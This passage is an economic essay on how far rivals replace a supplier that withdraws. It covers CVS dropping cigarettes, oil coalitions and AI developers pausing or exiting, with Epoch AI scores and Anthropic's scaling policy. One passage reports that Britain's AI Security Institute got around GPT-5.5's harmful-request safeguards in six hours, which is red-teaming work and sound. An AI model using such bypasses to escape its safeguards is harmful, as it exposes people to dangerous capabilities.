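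The 95 million figure is less certain than that. The model estimated that, relative to the other states, monthly purchases in the 13 states rose by 0.52 packs per smoker when CVS stopped selling cigarettes, then fell by 0.14 packs each month. Polinski and colleagues counted only the decline, because the rise was not statistically significant. Over eight months the decline adds up to 5.3 packs per smoker and the rise to about 4.2, so counting both leaves a fall of roughly one pack per smoker, or 20 million packs in all.

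If CVS had sold 3.4 percent of the cigarettes in those states, a 1 percent fall in sales would put L at about 0.7, and the smaller total would put it above 0.9. CVS's share was probably higher where it had the most shops, which would raise both figures. CVS also ran an anti-smoking campaign at the same time, which may explain some of the fall. The company paid for the study and employed everyone who wrote it.

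Two other groups of researchers found effects among similar smokers, those who smoke little or are thinking of giving up. Phillips and colleagues used a Census Bureau survey taken before and after the change. Daily smokers, who averaged 14 cigarettes a day, didn't cut down measurably more where CVS had a larger share of the pharmacies, but occasional smokers did. In the cities with the largest CVS presence, the number of cigarettes they smoked on days when they smoked fell by about 29 percent relative to cities with no CVS. That is a very large effect for one chain, and only about 170 of the occasional smokers surveyed lived in the comparison cities, so the size is doubtful even if the direction is right.

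Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that, after CVS stopped selling tobacco, attempts to quit smoking rose by 1.1 percentage points in the counties with the most CVS shops per person, compared with counties that had none (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2018, *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*). They found no significant effect on how often people smoked.

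Habit explains the pattern better than price. In the surveys that Phillips and colleagues cite, between 11 and 30 percent of cigarette purchases are unplanned. A pack-a-day smoker who finds none at CVS will stop somewhere else, but someone who buys a pack on impulse while collecting a prescription may not bother. When CVS announced the decision, its chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, and a colleague wrote that it alone might not lead many people to stop smoking, but that tobacco would become much harder to obtain if other retailers followed (Miller (2020), in *CVS' decision to stop cigarette sales likely led to more quit attempts*). By 2017 none of the other four largest pharmacy chains had followed.

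### Drugs for executions

Drug makers in Europe and the United States have refused to supply drugs for lethal injections. Their refusal ought to be harder to get round than CVS's, because only a few companies make any one of these drugs and a prison can't buy them over the counter. But an execution takes only a few doses, so a single pharmacy that can make the drug to order could supply a whole state. A state can also switch to another method of execution.

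The refusals have not stopped states determined to carry out executions. The United States executed 47 people in 2025, the most since 2009, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). That total is a poor guide to how much difference the refusals make, because demand for executions also rose. Florida, where the governor has sole authority to sign death warrants, accounted for 19. The other states executed 28 people, slightly more than the 25 executed in the whole country in 2024. Robin Maher, who directs the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, attributed the rise to pressure from the Trump administration. The total might have been higher still if every state could buy the drugs freely.

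A longer comparison has the opposite problem, because executions would have become rarer even if every drug company had kept selling. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida's Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025* notes that states executed people at higher rates in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the public supported the death penalty much more strongly. Fewer courts now pass death sentences. A better test would compare states that ran out of drugs with similar states that still had them, but officials have been making that harder. The Death Penalty Information Center (2026) documented new efforts in the first half of the year to conceal details of executions, including bans on media witnesses.

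Alabama has executed people with nitrogen gas, which doesn't require a drug maker's consent. Its execution of Anthony Boyd in 2025 lasted nearly 40 minutes and drew a dissent from three Supreme Court justices, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). If a state turns to gas because it can't get drugs, the drug makers' refusal prevents no execution and may make the death worse. But the refusal can delay executions in a state with no other lawful method ready, until that state finds a supplier or changes its law.

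## When several suppliers withdraw together

When CVS stopped selling tobacco, its chief medical officer expected cigarettes to become much harder to obtain if other chains followed, but its largest rivals kept selling them. A supplier that joins a withdrawal removes its own output and stops replacing the output that others have withdrawn, so L should fall as more suppliers join.

### How L falls as the group grows

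Suppose that a group of countries produces a share s of the world's oil. Each member cuts its output to an agreed cap and stays there whatever happens to the price. Only the outsiders, who produce the remaining 1 − s, pump more when the price rises. If they respond as strongly as the average producer, the supply elasticity of the whole market shrinks from η to (1 − s)η, and the formula for L becomes

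L = (1 − s)η ÷ ((1 − s)η − ε).

The table applies this to the average oil elasticities given earlier, 0.42 for supply and −0.33 for demand.

| Members' share of world supply (s) | Share of the withdrawn oil that outsiders replace (L) | Fall in world output per barrel withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 56% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 39% | 0.61 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

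These figures come from the formula, and nobody has observed a coalition of this kind. They assume that the cut is small enough for the elasticities to hold, that members keep to their caps, and that outsiders are as responsive as the average producer.

The first fifth of world supply to join the coalition lowers L by about 6 percentage points, and the last fifth lowers it by 20. A small coalition therefore achieves little more per barrel than a lone supplier.

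The assumption about how strongly outsiders respond to price matters most. Suppose that members hold half of world supply but outsiders are twice as responsive as the average producer. L is then 56 percent, the same as if nobody had joined. This would happen if the members were countries that never raise output when the price goes up, because their promise not to do so would change nothing. It also matters which producers stay out. Canada's Ecofiscal Commission says in *Arguments for and against “supply-side” climate policies* that OPEC could answer a Canadian cut by raising its own output by the same amount, to keep the price at the level it prefers.

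A higher supply elasticity also makes a partial coalition less effective. *Is restricting oil supply a viable climate policy?* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) uses an elasticity that puts L at 80 to 91 percent for a country acting alone. With that elasticity, outsiders would still replace 44 to 67 percent of a cut by a coalition with four fifths of world supply.

### Buying the fields that would replace the cut

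A coalition can also make outsiders less responsive by buying the fields they would otherwise open. Harstad (2012) proposed this in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* for countries that want to limit climate change when others won't join them.

Suppose a coalition estimates that each barrel of oil does $20 of harm and that its policy will raise the oil price from $65 to $75. It buys every foreign field where a barrel costs between $55 and $75 to extract, and keeps them closed. The owner of a $70 field would have earned $5 a barrel at the new price, and the coalition avoids $20 of harm a barrel, so any payment between $5 and $20 a barrel leaves both sides better off. A $45 field earns $30 a barrel, which is more than the harm, so the coalition lets its owner keep extracting.

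Once the coalition has bought these fields, it can cut its own output without outsiders raising theirs, because it owns every foreign field that a price of up to $75 would have made worth opening. L for that cut is therefore 0. Harstad told Mongabay (2012) that closing the purchased fields also reduces extraction directly, but that his result is more powerful because the purchases make foreign supply less sensitive to price.

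Some of the purchased fields would have been idle at $65 anyway. Paying to close them achieves nothing at today's price, but it stops them from opening when the price rises.

In Harstad's model, the coalition also benefits from no longer needing to restrict its own fuel consumption. Fuel then costs the same inside and outside its borders, so factory owners have no reason to move production abroad and less reason to lobby against the treaty.

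Harstad himself lists several obstacles. A country that has sold a deposit may later nationalise it, so the coalition might do better to lease deposits, paying each year to keep them unexploited. The coalition also has a reason to delay paying. A higher fuel price encourages outsiders to look for new deposits, either to exploit them or to sell them to the coalition. This last obstacle is serious for oil, because Ahlvik and colleagues found that companies discover about 4 percent less when a tax takes one more percentage point of their revenue. If discoveries respond that strongly to oil revenue, the coalition would have to keep buying deposits or pay outsiders not to explore.

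Governments and charities have paid for conservation abroad before, though on a smaller scale. In 1987 Conservation International and a private foundation paid $100,000 for $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt, and in return Bolivia agreed to protect almost 4 million acres of forest and grassland.

### A treaty among producers

In *The case for a supply-side climate treaty* (2019), Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues propose that countries producing fossil fuels agree to limit extraction and exploration. The treaty would supplement the Paris Agreement, under which each country limits the fuel burned within its borders. They argue that it would help even if many producers stayed out.

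Asheim and colleagues first argue that when members of the Paris Agreement burn less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more. A limit on supply raises the price instead, so drivers and factories use less oil even in countries that never signed an agreement. Outside producers still gain from pumping more, which is why Asheim and colleagues want limits on both supply and demand.

A treaty would also change what investors expect. A company that expects oil to stay expensive has more reason to develop batteries or heat pumps, and once these are cheap, countries outside the treaty will buy them too. If investors expect climate policy to fail, they invest less, clean technology stays expensive, and governments find it harder to act.

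Asheim and colleagues also describe the treaty as insurance. If the Paris Agreement works and demand for oil falls, the treaty costs producers little, because the fields it keeps closed would not have been worth developing. If the Paris Agreement fails, producers lose profits, but the treaty is the only thing holding back extraction.

The last argument is that oil exporters might prefer limits on supply to limits on demand. Lower demand reduces the value of all their reserves. Under a supply treaty with free extraction permits, they give up some reserves but sell the rest at a higher price. Ahlvik and colleagues likewise found that higher production taxes worldwide would shift income from consumers to producers. This shift helps to recruit exporters, but gives importing countries and companies that depend on fossil fuels a reason to resist.

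Asheim and colleagues expect a supply treaty to be easier to enforce than a limit on demand, because inspectors can monitor extraction and there are far fewer major producers than consumers. They acknowledge that each country would still bear the cost of its own restraint while everyone shares the benefit. They leave open how to design and police a treaty, and how a country that takes the lead could win over its own oil industry.

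### Matching cuts in supply and demand

If producers cut oil supply and buyers cut demand by the same amount, the price doesn't change, so nobody else produces or uses more to offset either cut. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest, 2022) applies this to government policy and argues that a coalition can avoid such leakage by restricting drilling and fuel use together.

The two cuts must match in barrels. If the coalition closes a million barrels a day of production but reduces its consumption by only 600,000, the unmatched 400,000 raises the price. Other producers replace 56 percent of those barrels, or 224,000, and world production falls by 776,000.

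In this simple formula, the match doesn't make either policy save more oil than it would alone. It only makes the combined saving predictable.

Prest points out that analysts usually ask about leakage when a government restricts drilling, but rarely when it tightens fuel economy standards for cars. He cites a study of Norway in which the best policy makes about two-thirds of the cuts on the supply side and one-third on the demand side.

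Timing is a practical difficulty. A fuel economy standard reduces consumption as people replace their cars, while a halt to leasing may not reduce output for a decade. Unless a government plans for that gap, the price will fall at first and rise later, and each change will cause some leakage.

### Why a member gains by leaving

In a market of 100 million barrels a day, one country that withdraws 1 million raises the price by about 1.3 percent. If producers of four fifths of the world's oil hold their output fixed, the same cut raises the price by 2.4 percent, because fewer producers respond. A member therefore gains most by quitting and pumping more when the coalition loses the least of its cut to replacement.

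A member also bears little of the harm from its own extra output. Suppose an extra barrel earns a country $20 and causes $20 of climate damage worldwide. If the country suffers a fiftieth of that damage, it loses only 40 cents.

Economists have modelled how large a coalition can grow under these conditions. In one model Harstad describes, identical countries first decide whether to join, and the members then choose their climate policy together. A country that joins must cut its own consumption drastically, while each existing member cuts only a little more in response, so the coalition ends up with just three members.

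Harstad's market for deposits helps those members, but paying outsiders to leave fuel in the ground can discourage them from joining. If the coalition has to compensate each outside country in full, staying out is so profitable that only two countries join. If it has to compensate only the owners of the fuel, every country may join, provided that demand responds much less to price than supply does. These results show that the effect is possible, but the exact numbers mean little because they depend on identical countries and simple cost curves.

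A country's temptation to defect from a treaty also depends on whether the treaty limits supply, demand or both. Asheim and Harstad (2026), in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, show that when a treaty limits only demand, the price of fuel falls and a country that defects gains more from trade. They conclude that a treaty must balance supply and demand measures to be self-enforcing. This is a stronger reason to combine the two than leakage is, because it concerns whether the treaty survives.

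OPEC's members have a better reason to stay together, since they restrict output to raise their own income. Even so, Angola left in 2024, and in April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+, a wider group that includes other producers, from the start of May. *UAE’s departure from OPEC ‘radical move’* (2026), by New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, reports that the Emirati government said it was time to focus on its national interests. David Keat, an energy expert, thought it wanted to pump more than its quota allowed once shipping through the Strait of Hormuz returned to normal after the war. That is his interpretation, not the government's, and the war had pushed oil to about $111 a barrel, which makes this an unusual time to judge a cartel by. The Emirates had been a member since 1967, so members tempted to leave don't always do so quickly.

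### How a first mover can bring others in

A country that cuts its oil output first can make the next country's cut more effective. Withholding a barrel lowers world output by 0.44 of a barrel when no other country has joined, and by 0.61 when producers of half the world's oil have. A government that cares about world output as well as its own revenue therefore achieves more for the same loss, so it may join a large group after refusing to act alone. But the higher price also makes staying out more profitable, and the formula can't determine which motive will be stronger.

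Early members can also promise to cut further if others join, which limits what they lose if nobody does. Proposals for a joint AI slowdown use the same logic. Jimmy Carter's government instead restricted its arms sales before negotiating with Moscow in 1977 and 1978, and the two governments reached no agreement.

Asheim and colleagues suggest that rich producers with ambitious climate policies first stop exploring in some of their territory, such as the Arctic. These countries would then invite every producer to submit a plan for its own moratoria and a cap on yearly extraction. Countries with large but low-value coal deposits could say what compensation they needed.

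The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, which Denmark and Costa Rica founded in 2021, is the closest real attempt at the first step. Its *Our Members* page says core members must end new licensing rounds and set a date for ending production, associates take partial measures, and "friends" are still working towards a policy. The alliance had 24 members by December 2023, twice as many as at its launch, according to Power Technology's *Anti-oil and gas alliance strengthens as COP28 negotiations falter*. Before New Zealand left, the alliance's *Who We Are* page listed 15 core members (including France, Spain, Greenland and Quebec), two associates and seven friends.

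The alliance's members produce too little oil to affect replacement. Reuters' *COP27* reported in 2022 that none of them had significant production. Even if they produced 1 percent of the world's oil, L would still round to 56 percent. Reuters' *'Beyond Oil' alliance lands members, but shunned by UK climate summit host* noted at the launch that the alliance deals only with extraction, so it doesn't ask members to match their cuts with lower consumption. Its founders hoped mainly to inspire others.

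The alliance's growth is weak evidence that this works. Countries with little oil give up little by joining, and some had already decided to stop exploring. New Zealand banned new offshore exploration in 2018, three years before the alliance existed. After a change of government in 2023, the alliance warned the new ministers that repealing the ban would breach New Zealand's commitment. They went ahead with the repeal, and New Zealand left on 21 June 2025, according to the alliance's *New Zealand leaves the Beyond Oil & Gas Alliance*. Climate change minister Simon Watts said falling gas production threatened the country's energy supply (RNZ, 2025), and the government set aside $200 million to invest in new gas fields. The alliance could take away New Zealand's membership but had no other penalty.

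Colombia, a larger producer, stopped awarding new oil and gas exploration contracts under President Gustavo Petro. In April 2026 it launched a coalition in Santa Marta, where 57 countries discussed how to move away from fossil fuels. By November it had left the coalition, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). The reporter, Steven Grattan, linked the exit to the election of Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August promising to revive exploration. The new environment minister said the earlier restrictions had contributed to gas shortages and forced some industries to burn dirtier fuels. The other members carried on. Ireland and Tuvalu are due to take over the leadership, and a second conference is planned for July 2027.

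## What an AI developer's exit would remove and what it would free

World oil output is a sum, so every country that joins a coalition of producers changes the total a little. The frontier of AI capability, however, is set by the best developer alone. Suppose five developers' best models score 90, 88, 80, 75 and 70 on a test. The frontier stays at 90 even if the four developers behind the leader all close. If only the leader closes and withdraws its model, the frontier falls to 88.

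Closing an oil field leaves the remaining oil in the ground, but when an AI developer closes, most of its resources become available to rivals, including its chips, researchers, investors and customers.

### How far behind the runner-up is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 162.5, and the best model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, scored 161.7. The top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate OpenAI would have needed about 20 days to close the gap. A separate Epoch AI estimate of 15 points a year since April 2024 gives 19 days.

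If Anthropic had stopped training new models that day but kept selling Claude Fable 5, the frontier would have stood still until OpenAI passed it, then followed OpenAI's path. If both developers were advancing at the same pace, the world would have reached every later level about 20 days late. Over a year, OpenAI would have supplied all but 0.8 of the 14 points Anthropic would have added, which puts L at about 0.95. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped, the next developer was Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, at 157.3. The delay would then have been about four and a half months, and L over the first year about 0.63.

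The 20-day figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 159.3 to 165.8 for the Anthropic model and 159.0 to 164.9 for the OpenAI model. These ranges overlap so much that the index can't establish which model was ahead, and an error of three points corresponds to about 11 weeks of progress.

The gap has also varied widely. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. Seven weeks understates the gap between developers, because a developer often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 at the top after two months, but no other developer passed GPT-5 until Google did so 103 days after GPT-5's release.

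Epoch AI's table can also show what would remain without one developer. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026.

| Date | Best score | Best score without OpenAI | Difference at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 150.0 | 146.9 (xAI) | 2.6 months |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 153.1 (Google) | 1.7 months |
| 1 June 2026 | 161.7 | 157.7 (Anthropic) | 3.4 months |
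| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 (Anthropic) | none |

The last column assumes that the other developers would have released the same models on the same dates. They might have moved faster with OpenAI's chips and customers, or more slowly without OpenAI's methods to copy. Anthropic set no record on this index between September 2024 and 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, so by the same calculation its exit before that release would not have lowered the frontier.

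### What one score leaves out

The size of the gap between the leading model and the runner-up depends partly on which tests go into the index. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led it by 66 points to 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Four days later the company added new tests and dropped one that the best models had nearly mastered, and the scores became 57 and 55. After another revision three days later, both models scored 53, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

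The total also hides differences between fields. In those tests, Fable 5.1 did better at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra did better at automating office tasks and software work in a command line. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that scores on different tests are well correlated even across fields, which is a fair reason to use one number. But someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to know the gap in that field, which may be longer or shorter than the average.

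Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40 percent of the cost per task. If OpenAI had left, the top score would have stayed the same, but reaching it would have cost about two and a half times as much. A model's score also depends on how much computing its user pays for. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that in late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting but tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

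Epoch AI's table omits the most capable models that developers keep from the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos series, so a developer may be further ahead or behind than its released products suggest. Developers' own estimates are no substitute. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it put itself three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro scored 149.2, a level the frontier had passed eight and a half months earlier.

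### Chips, staff, money and customers

Rivals would probably want the chips most. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000 (Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*). AI chips also need advanced memory, which only three companies make. The chairman of one of them expects demand for memory to exceed supply by about 20 percent through 2030, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. With hardware this scarce, chips that a developer gave up would soon be back in use.

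Several things would slow the reuse of the developer's chips. A cloud company that owns the chips can rent them to someone else once the contract allows, but a developer that owns its data centres has to find a buyer or a tenant. Engineers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips need time to adapt it to Google's or Amazon's. American export controls keep most advanced chips out of China, although Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that smugglers had brought into China or that it had used remotely in Thailand. An American developer's chips would therefore go mostly to other American developers, which are the closest to the frontier.

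Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, even if an exiting developer destroyed its chips and they made up 30 percent of the total, new ones would bring capacity back to its old level in about three and a half months. Capacity would still be 30 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, or about three and a half months behind schedule.

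Researchers can move almost as easily as drilling rigs. Courts in California, where the largest American developers have their headquarters, generally won't enforce a contract that bars an employee from joining a competitor. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as hiring heavily in June 2026, and reported that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times a typical professor's salary.

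These reports show demand for staff but not how many would move to another developer. Researchers who agreed with their employer's reasons for closing might refuse to do the same work elsewhere, and some would retire or start companies. Those who did move would take their know-how with them, although trade-secret law limits what they may use. A developer that hired them could gain a closed rival's expertise without taking over the company, whereas Rosneft did not get ExxonMobil's expertise when it took over the Sakhalin-1 wells.

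A developer's closure would free up for rivals only the money that investors would have put into it later. Investors can't recover what the developer has already spent on salaries and training runs, and the closure would destroy most of the value of their shares. Some of the later money might leave AI altogether if the closure frightened investors.

More money would not help every rival equally either. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on shipping it advanced chips, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. When the supply of chips is nearly fixed, extra money at first mostly raises their price, but over several years it also pays for new factories. The memory maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July 2026 by listing its shares in New York, partly because of AI demand.

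Customers could switch fastest. OpenAI priced GPT‑6 Astra the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1, and said it would also sell the model through Amazon's cloud service (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Two months later, both companies were selling new versions at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Both models are available through cloud services that many businesses already use.

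A business that switches models still has to retest its software and rewrite some of it. TecAdmin's guide, for example, warns that users can't turn off Fable 5.2's reasoning and that the model returns an error if a program forces it to use a particular tool. This work is small compared with what an air force has to do to change its fighters.

Answering customers' requests takes chips, as training does. If customers moved to rivals within days but the chips took months, rivals would have to serve the new customers with hardware they had meant to use for training, or turn some of them away. An exit could therefore briefly slow rivals' research before the freed chips, staff and money began to speed it up.

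### A model of the longer run

The runner-up gap measures only how far the frontier falls back at first. In the longer run, progress depends on how much research developers do in total, and an exit reduces that only to the extent that nobody reuses the inputs. Research effort doesn't translate one for one into progress, because several developers often work on the same problem and find the same answer. Economists who model growth commonly allow for this by raising the total research input to a power below one:

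speed of progress ∝ (total research input)^k, with k between 0 and 1.

If k is 0.5, doubling the total input makes progress 41 percent faster. Suppose that a developer holds a share s of all inputs and leaves, and that rivals reuse a fraction r of what it had. The total falls to 1 − s(1 − r) of its old level, so

new speed ÷ old speed = (1 − s(1 − r))^k.

With a 30 percent share and 80 percent reuse, the total falls to 0.94. The square root of that is about 0.97, so progress that would have taken a year takes about 11 days longer. With 20 percent reuse, the total falls to 0.76 and the same progress takes about 54 days longer. The table gives results for other values of k.

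| Share of the inputs that rivals reuse | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 days | 11 days | 23 days |
| 50% | 15 days | 31 days | 64 days |
| 20% | 26 days | 54 days | 115 days |
| None | 34 days | 71 days | 156 days |

All these numbers are illustrative. The 30 percent share isn't an estimate for any real developer, and the values of k are assumptions. In this example, replacement can come from rivals already doing some of the same work and from rivals reusing the freed inputs. With k at 0.5 and no reuse, losing 30 percent of the inputs slows progress by only 16 percent because of that overlap. With 80 percent reuse, progress slows by 3 percent, a tenth of the developer's share of the inputs, so L is about 0.9. With 20 percent reuse, L is about 0.57.

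Unlike the runner-up gap, the delay also grows with time. At 20 percent reuse, a developer's exit would delay five years' progress by about nine months if its share stayed at 30 percent. That is a strong assumption, since rivals would have five years to buy the inputs they lacked at first.

China's progress offers a rough check on the model. Transformer estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing as China, and that this gives American models a lead of about seven months. Epoch AI found the same average lag for Chinese models since 2023. If Chinese developers learned only from their own research and had a tenth of the inputs, a k of 0.5 would let them advance at about a third of the American speed, and they would fall another eight months behind each year. They haven't fallen behind that fast. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached a score that the frontier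 had passed only about four months before.

Chinese developers must therefore be getting much of their progress from research done elsewhere, whether by reading published work or, as US officials allege, by training on the answers of American models. That supports treating research as one shared pool. It also means a developer's share of the chips is a poor guide to how much other developers depend on its ideas.

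The estimate that a tenfold difference in computing is worth seven months suggests smaller effects than the middle column of the table. By that measure, developers who lost 24 percent of their total computing would be about 25 days behind, and those who lost 6 percent would be about 6 days behind. These lags wouldn't grow each year. But the estimate comes from comparing followers with leaders, and followers who can copy methods may need fewer chips than developers who have to find them.

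### The case for leaving

Some people who think advanced AI could kill everyone argue that one of the leading developers should close and say why, partly because they expect this to alarm governments. Other parts of their case deal more directly with whether other developers would take its place.

They argue that a developer's share of the chips understates its contribution. Many important advances came from small teams working in directions that were unpopular at the time, so removing a few people might have delayed those advances by far more than a month. The main example is OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released them in September 2024, when other developers had only been experimenting with the idea, and rivals then spent heavily on it. Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year after that, compared with 6 for models without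 this kind of reasoning. If the first reasoning models had come a year later and progress had continued at the slower rate until then, the index would have been 8 points lower, which is about seven months of progress at the faster rate.

That calculation assumes that nobody else would have produced a reasoning model within the year. Several developers already had the idea and the means to test it, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI. The argument for leaving is stronger before a developer has shown that a method works than afterwards, because rivals cannot unlearn it.

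Advocates also doubt that a careful developer does much good by staying. If making powerful AI safe is easy, they say, whoever leads will manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If it is very hard, the careful developer will fail too. Its presence makes a difference only if the difficulty is in between, so that a more careful developer would succeed where a less careful one would fail.

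The reply is that this middle range may be wide, and that losing control isn't the only danger. Developers differ in whom they allow to use dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards meant to block harmful requests, although Transformer judged the model nearly as good at cyberattacks as a Mythos model that Anthropic was holding back. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a way around those safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI said it had then fixed the flaw. If an exit moves users and chips from a stricter developer to a looser one, the harm per unit of capability can rise even though frontier capabilities arrive a little later.

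Critics add that a company that has closed can't do safety research. Advocates answer that much of this research can use existing models, and that a developer could stop making its models more capable and spend its whole budget on safety until the money ran out. Under the model above, the case for this second option is stronger than they claim. A developer that kept its 30 percent of the inputs and used none of them to advance the frontier would delay a year's progress by 71 days, compared with 11 days if it closed and rivals reused 80 percent of those inputs. Rivals couldn't use its chips for as long as it could pay for them.

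The developer would have difficulty keeping its income, because customers would start to leave once rivals' models were clearly better. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which would shorten the delay. Investors might sue, though Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh the public interest as well as shareholders' returns.

A short pause would harm the developer less than an exit, but it would also achieve less. If a developer with 30 percent of the inputs used them only for safety research for three months, it would delay the frontier by about 15 days, assuming k is 0.5. Its rivals would gain about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index during the pause. Had Anthropic done this in September 2026, it would have returned about ten weeks behind OpenAI. A company can recover from that, but it probably can't reassemble after its staff have taken other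 jobs. Critics of a full shutdown therefore object that it can happen only once, and that a developer should save it until it has evidence that would persuade its rivals' own researchers. They also think a shutdown by a company far behind the frontier would probably look like a business failure.

### Whether the remaining developers would race harder

Each developer can justify its pace by pointing to its competitors, as Anthropic has done. If one exits, the others have one fewer competitor to point to, but the pressure on them eases only if that was the competitor they feared most.

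The effect of an exit depends heavily on which developer leaves. In Epoch AI's September scores, OpenAI was 0.8 points behind Anthropic and 4.4 points ahead of Moonshot. If Anthropic had left, OpenAI would have gone from a near tie to a lead of almost four months, and it could have spent some of that time on more careful testing without losing first place. If Moonshot had left, Anthropic and OpenAI would still have been about 20 days apart and under the same pressure.

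A developer with a longer lead can slow down, but it may choose not to. The remaining developers would also be competing for the departed company's customers, and the first to offer them a better model would win most of them, which gives each developer more reason to move fast. On the other hand, two developers can agree to slow down more easily than three, and each can watch the other more closely. Which effect is larger depends on what the remaining companies want. A company that races because it fears being overtaken by a careless rival has reason to slow down when that rival leaves, but one that races for the market doesn't.

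The comfortable lead might not last either. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, and Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). If Anthropic had left then, OpenAI would have had Google as a close rival instead of Moonshot four months behind.

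## What the pauses and withdrawals of 2026 show about AI

No leading AI developer has closed, so nobody has observed how much of a closed developer's work its rivals would replace. But Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped something temporarily in 2026, sometimes by choice and sometimes under government orders. The results partly test developers' predictions about one another.

### The prediction in the developers' own words

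Anthropic has long justified its work with a version of "others will supply it anyway". In a passage reproduced in Lawfare, it called building AI a "calculated bet" and argued that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

Until February 2026, however, Anthropic's policy also included a promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed that promise. "What matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole," Anthropic wrote. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

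Anthropic expected and feared that one developer would pause while less careful ones carried on, but it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The new policy still allows for a pause. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such a pause can therefore hold back the frontier by no more than the length of Anthropic's lead. A lead of 20 days, like the one on Epoch AI's index in September, would hardly count as significant.

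In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is". That is true of any leader that stops for long enough, but how much the pause achieves depends on how far behind the next laboratory is. The passage gives no figure for that gap, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a rough one in November, when he wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong).

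In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it has products to sell and benefits if people believe that its stopping would achieve little. It may also benefit from looking cautious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the June paper appeared days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. These motives are a reason to look for outside evidence, but they don't make the prediction wrong.

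### Holding back finished models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article critical of Anthropic.

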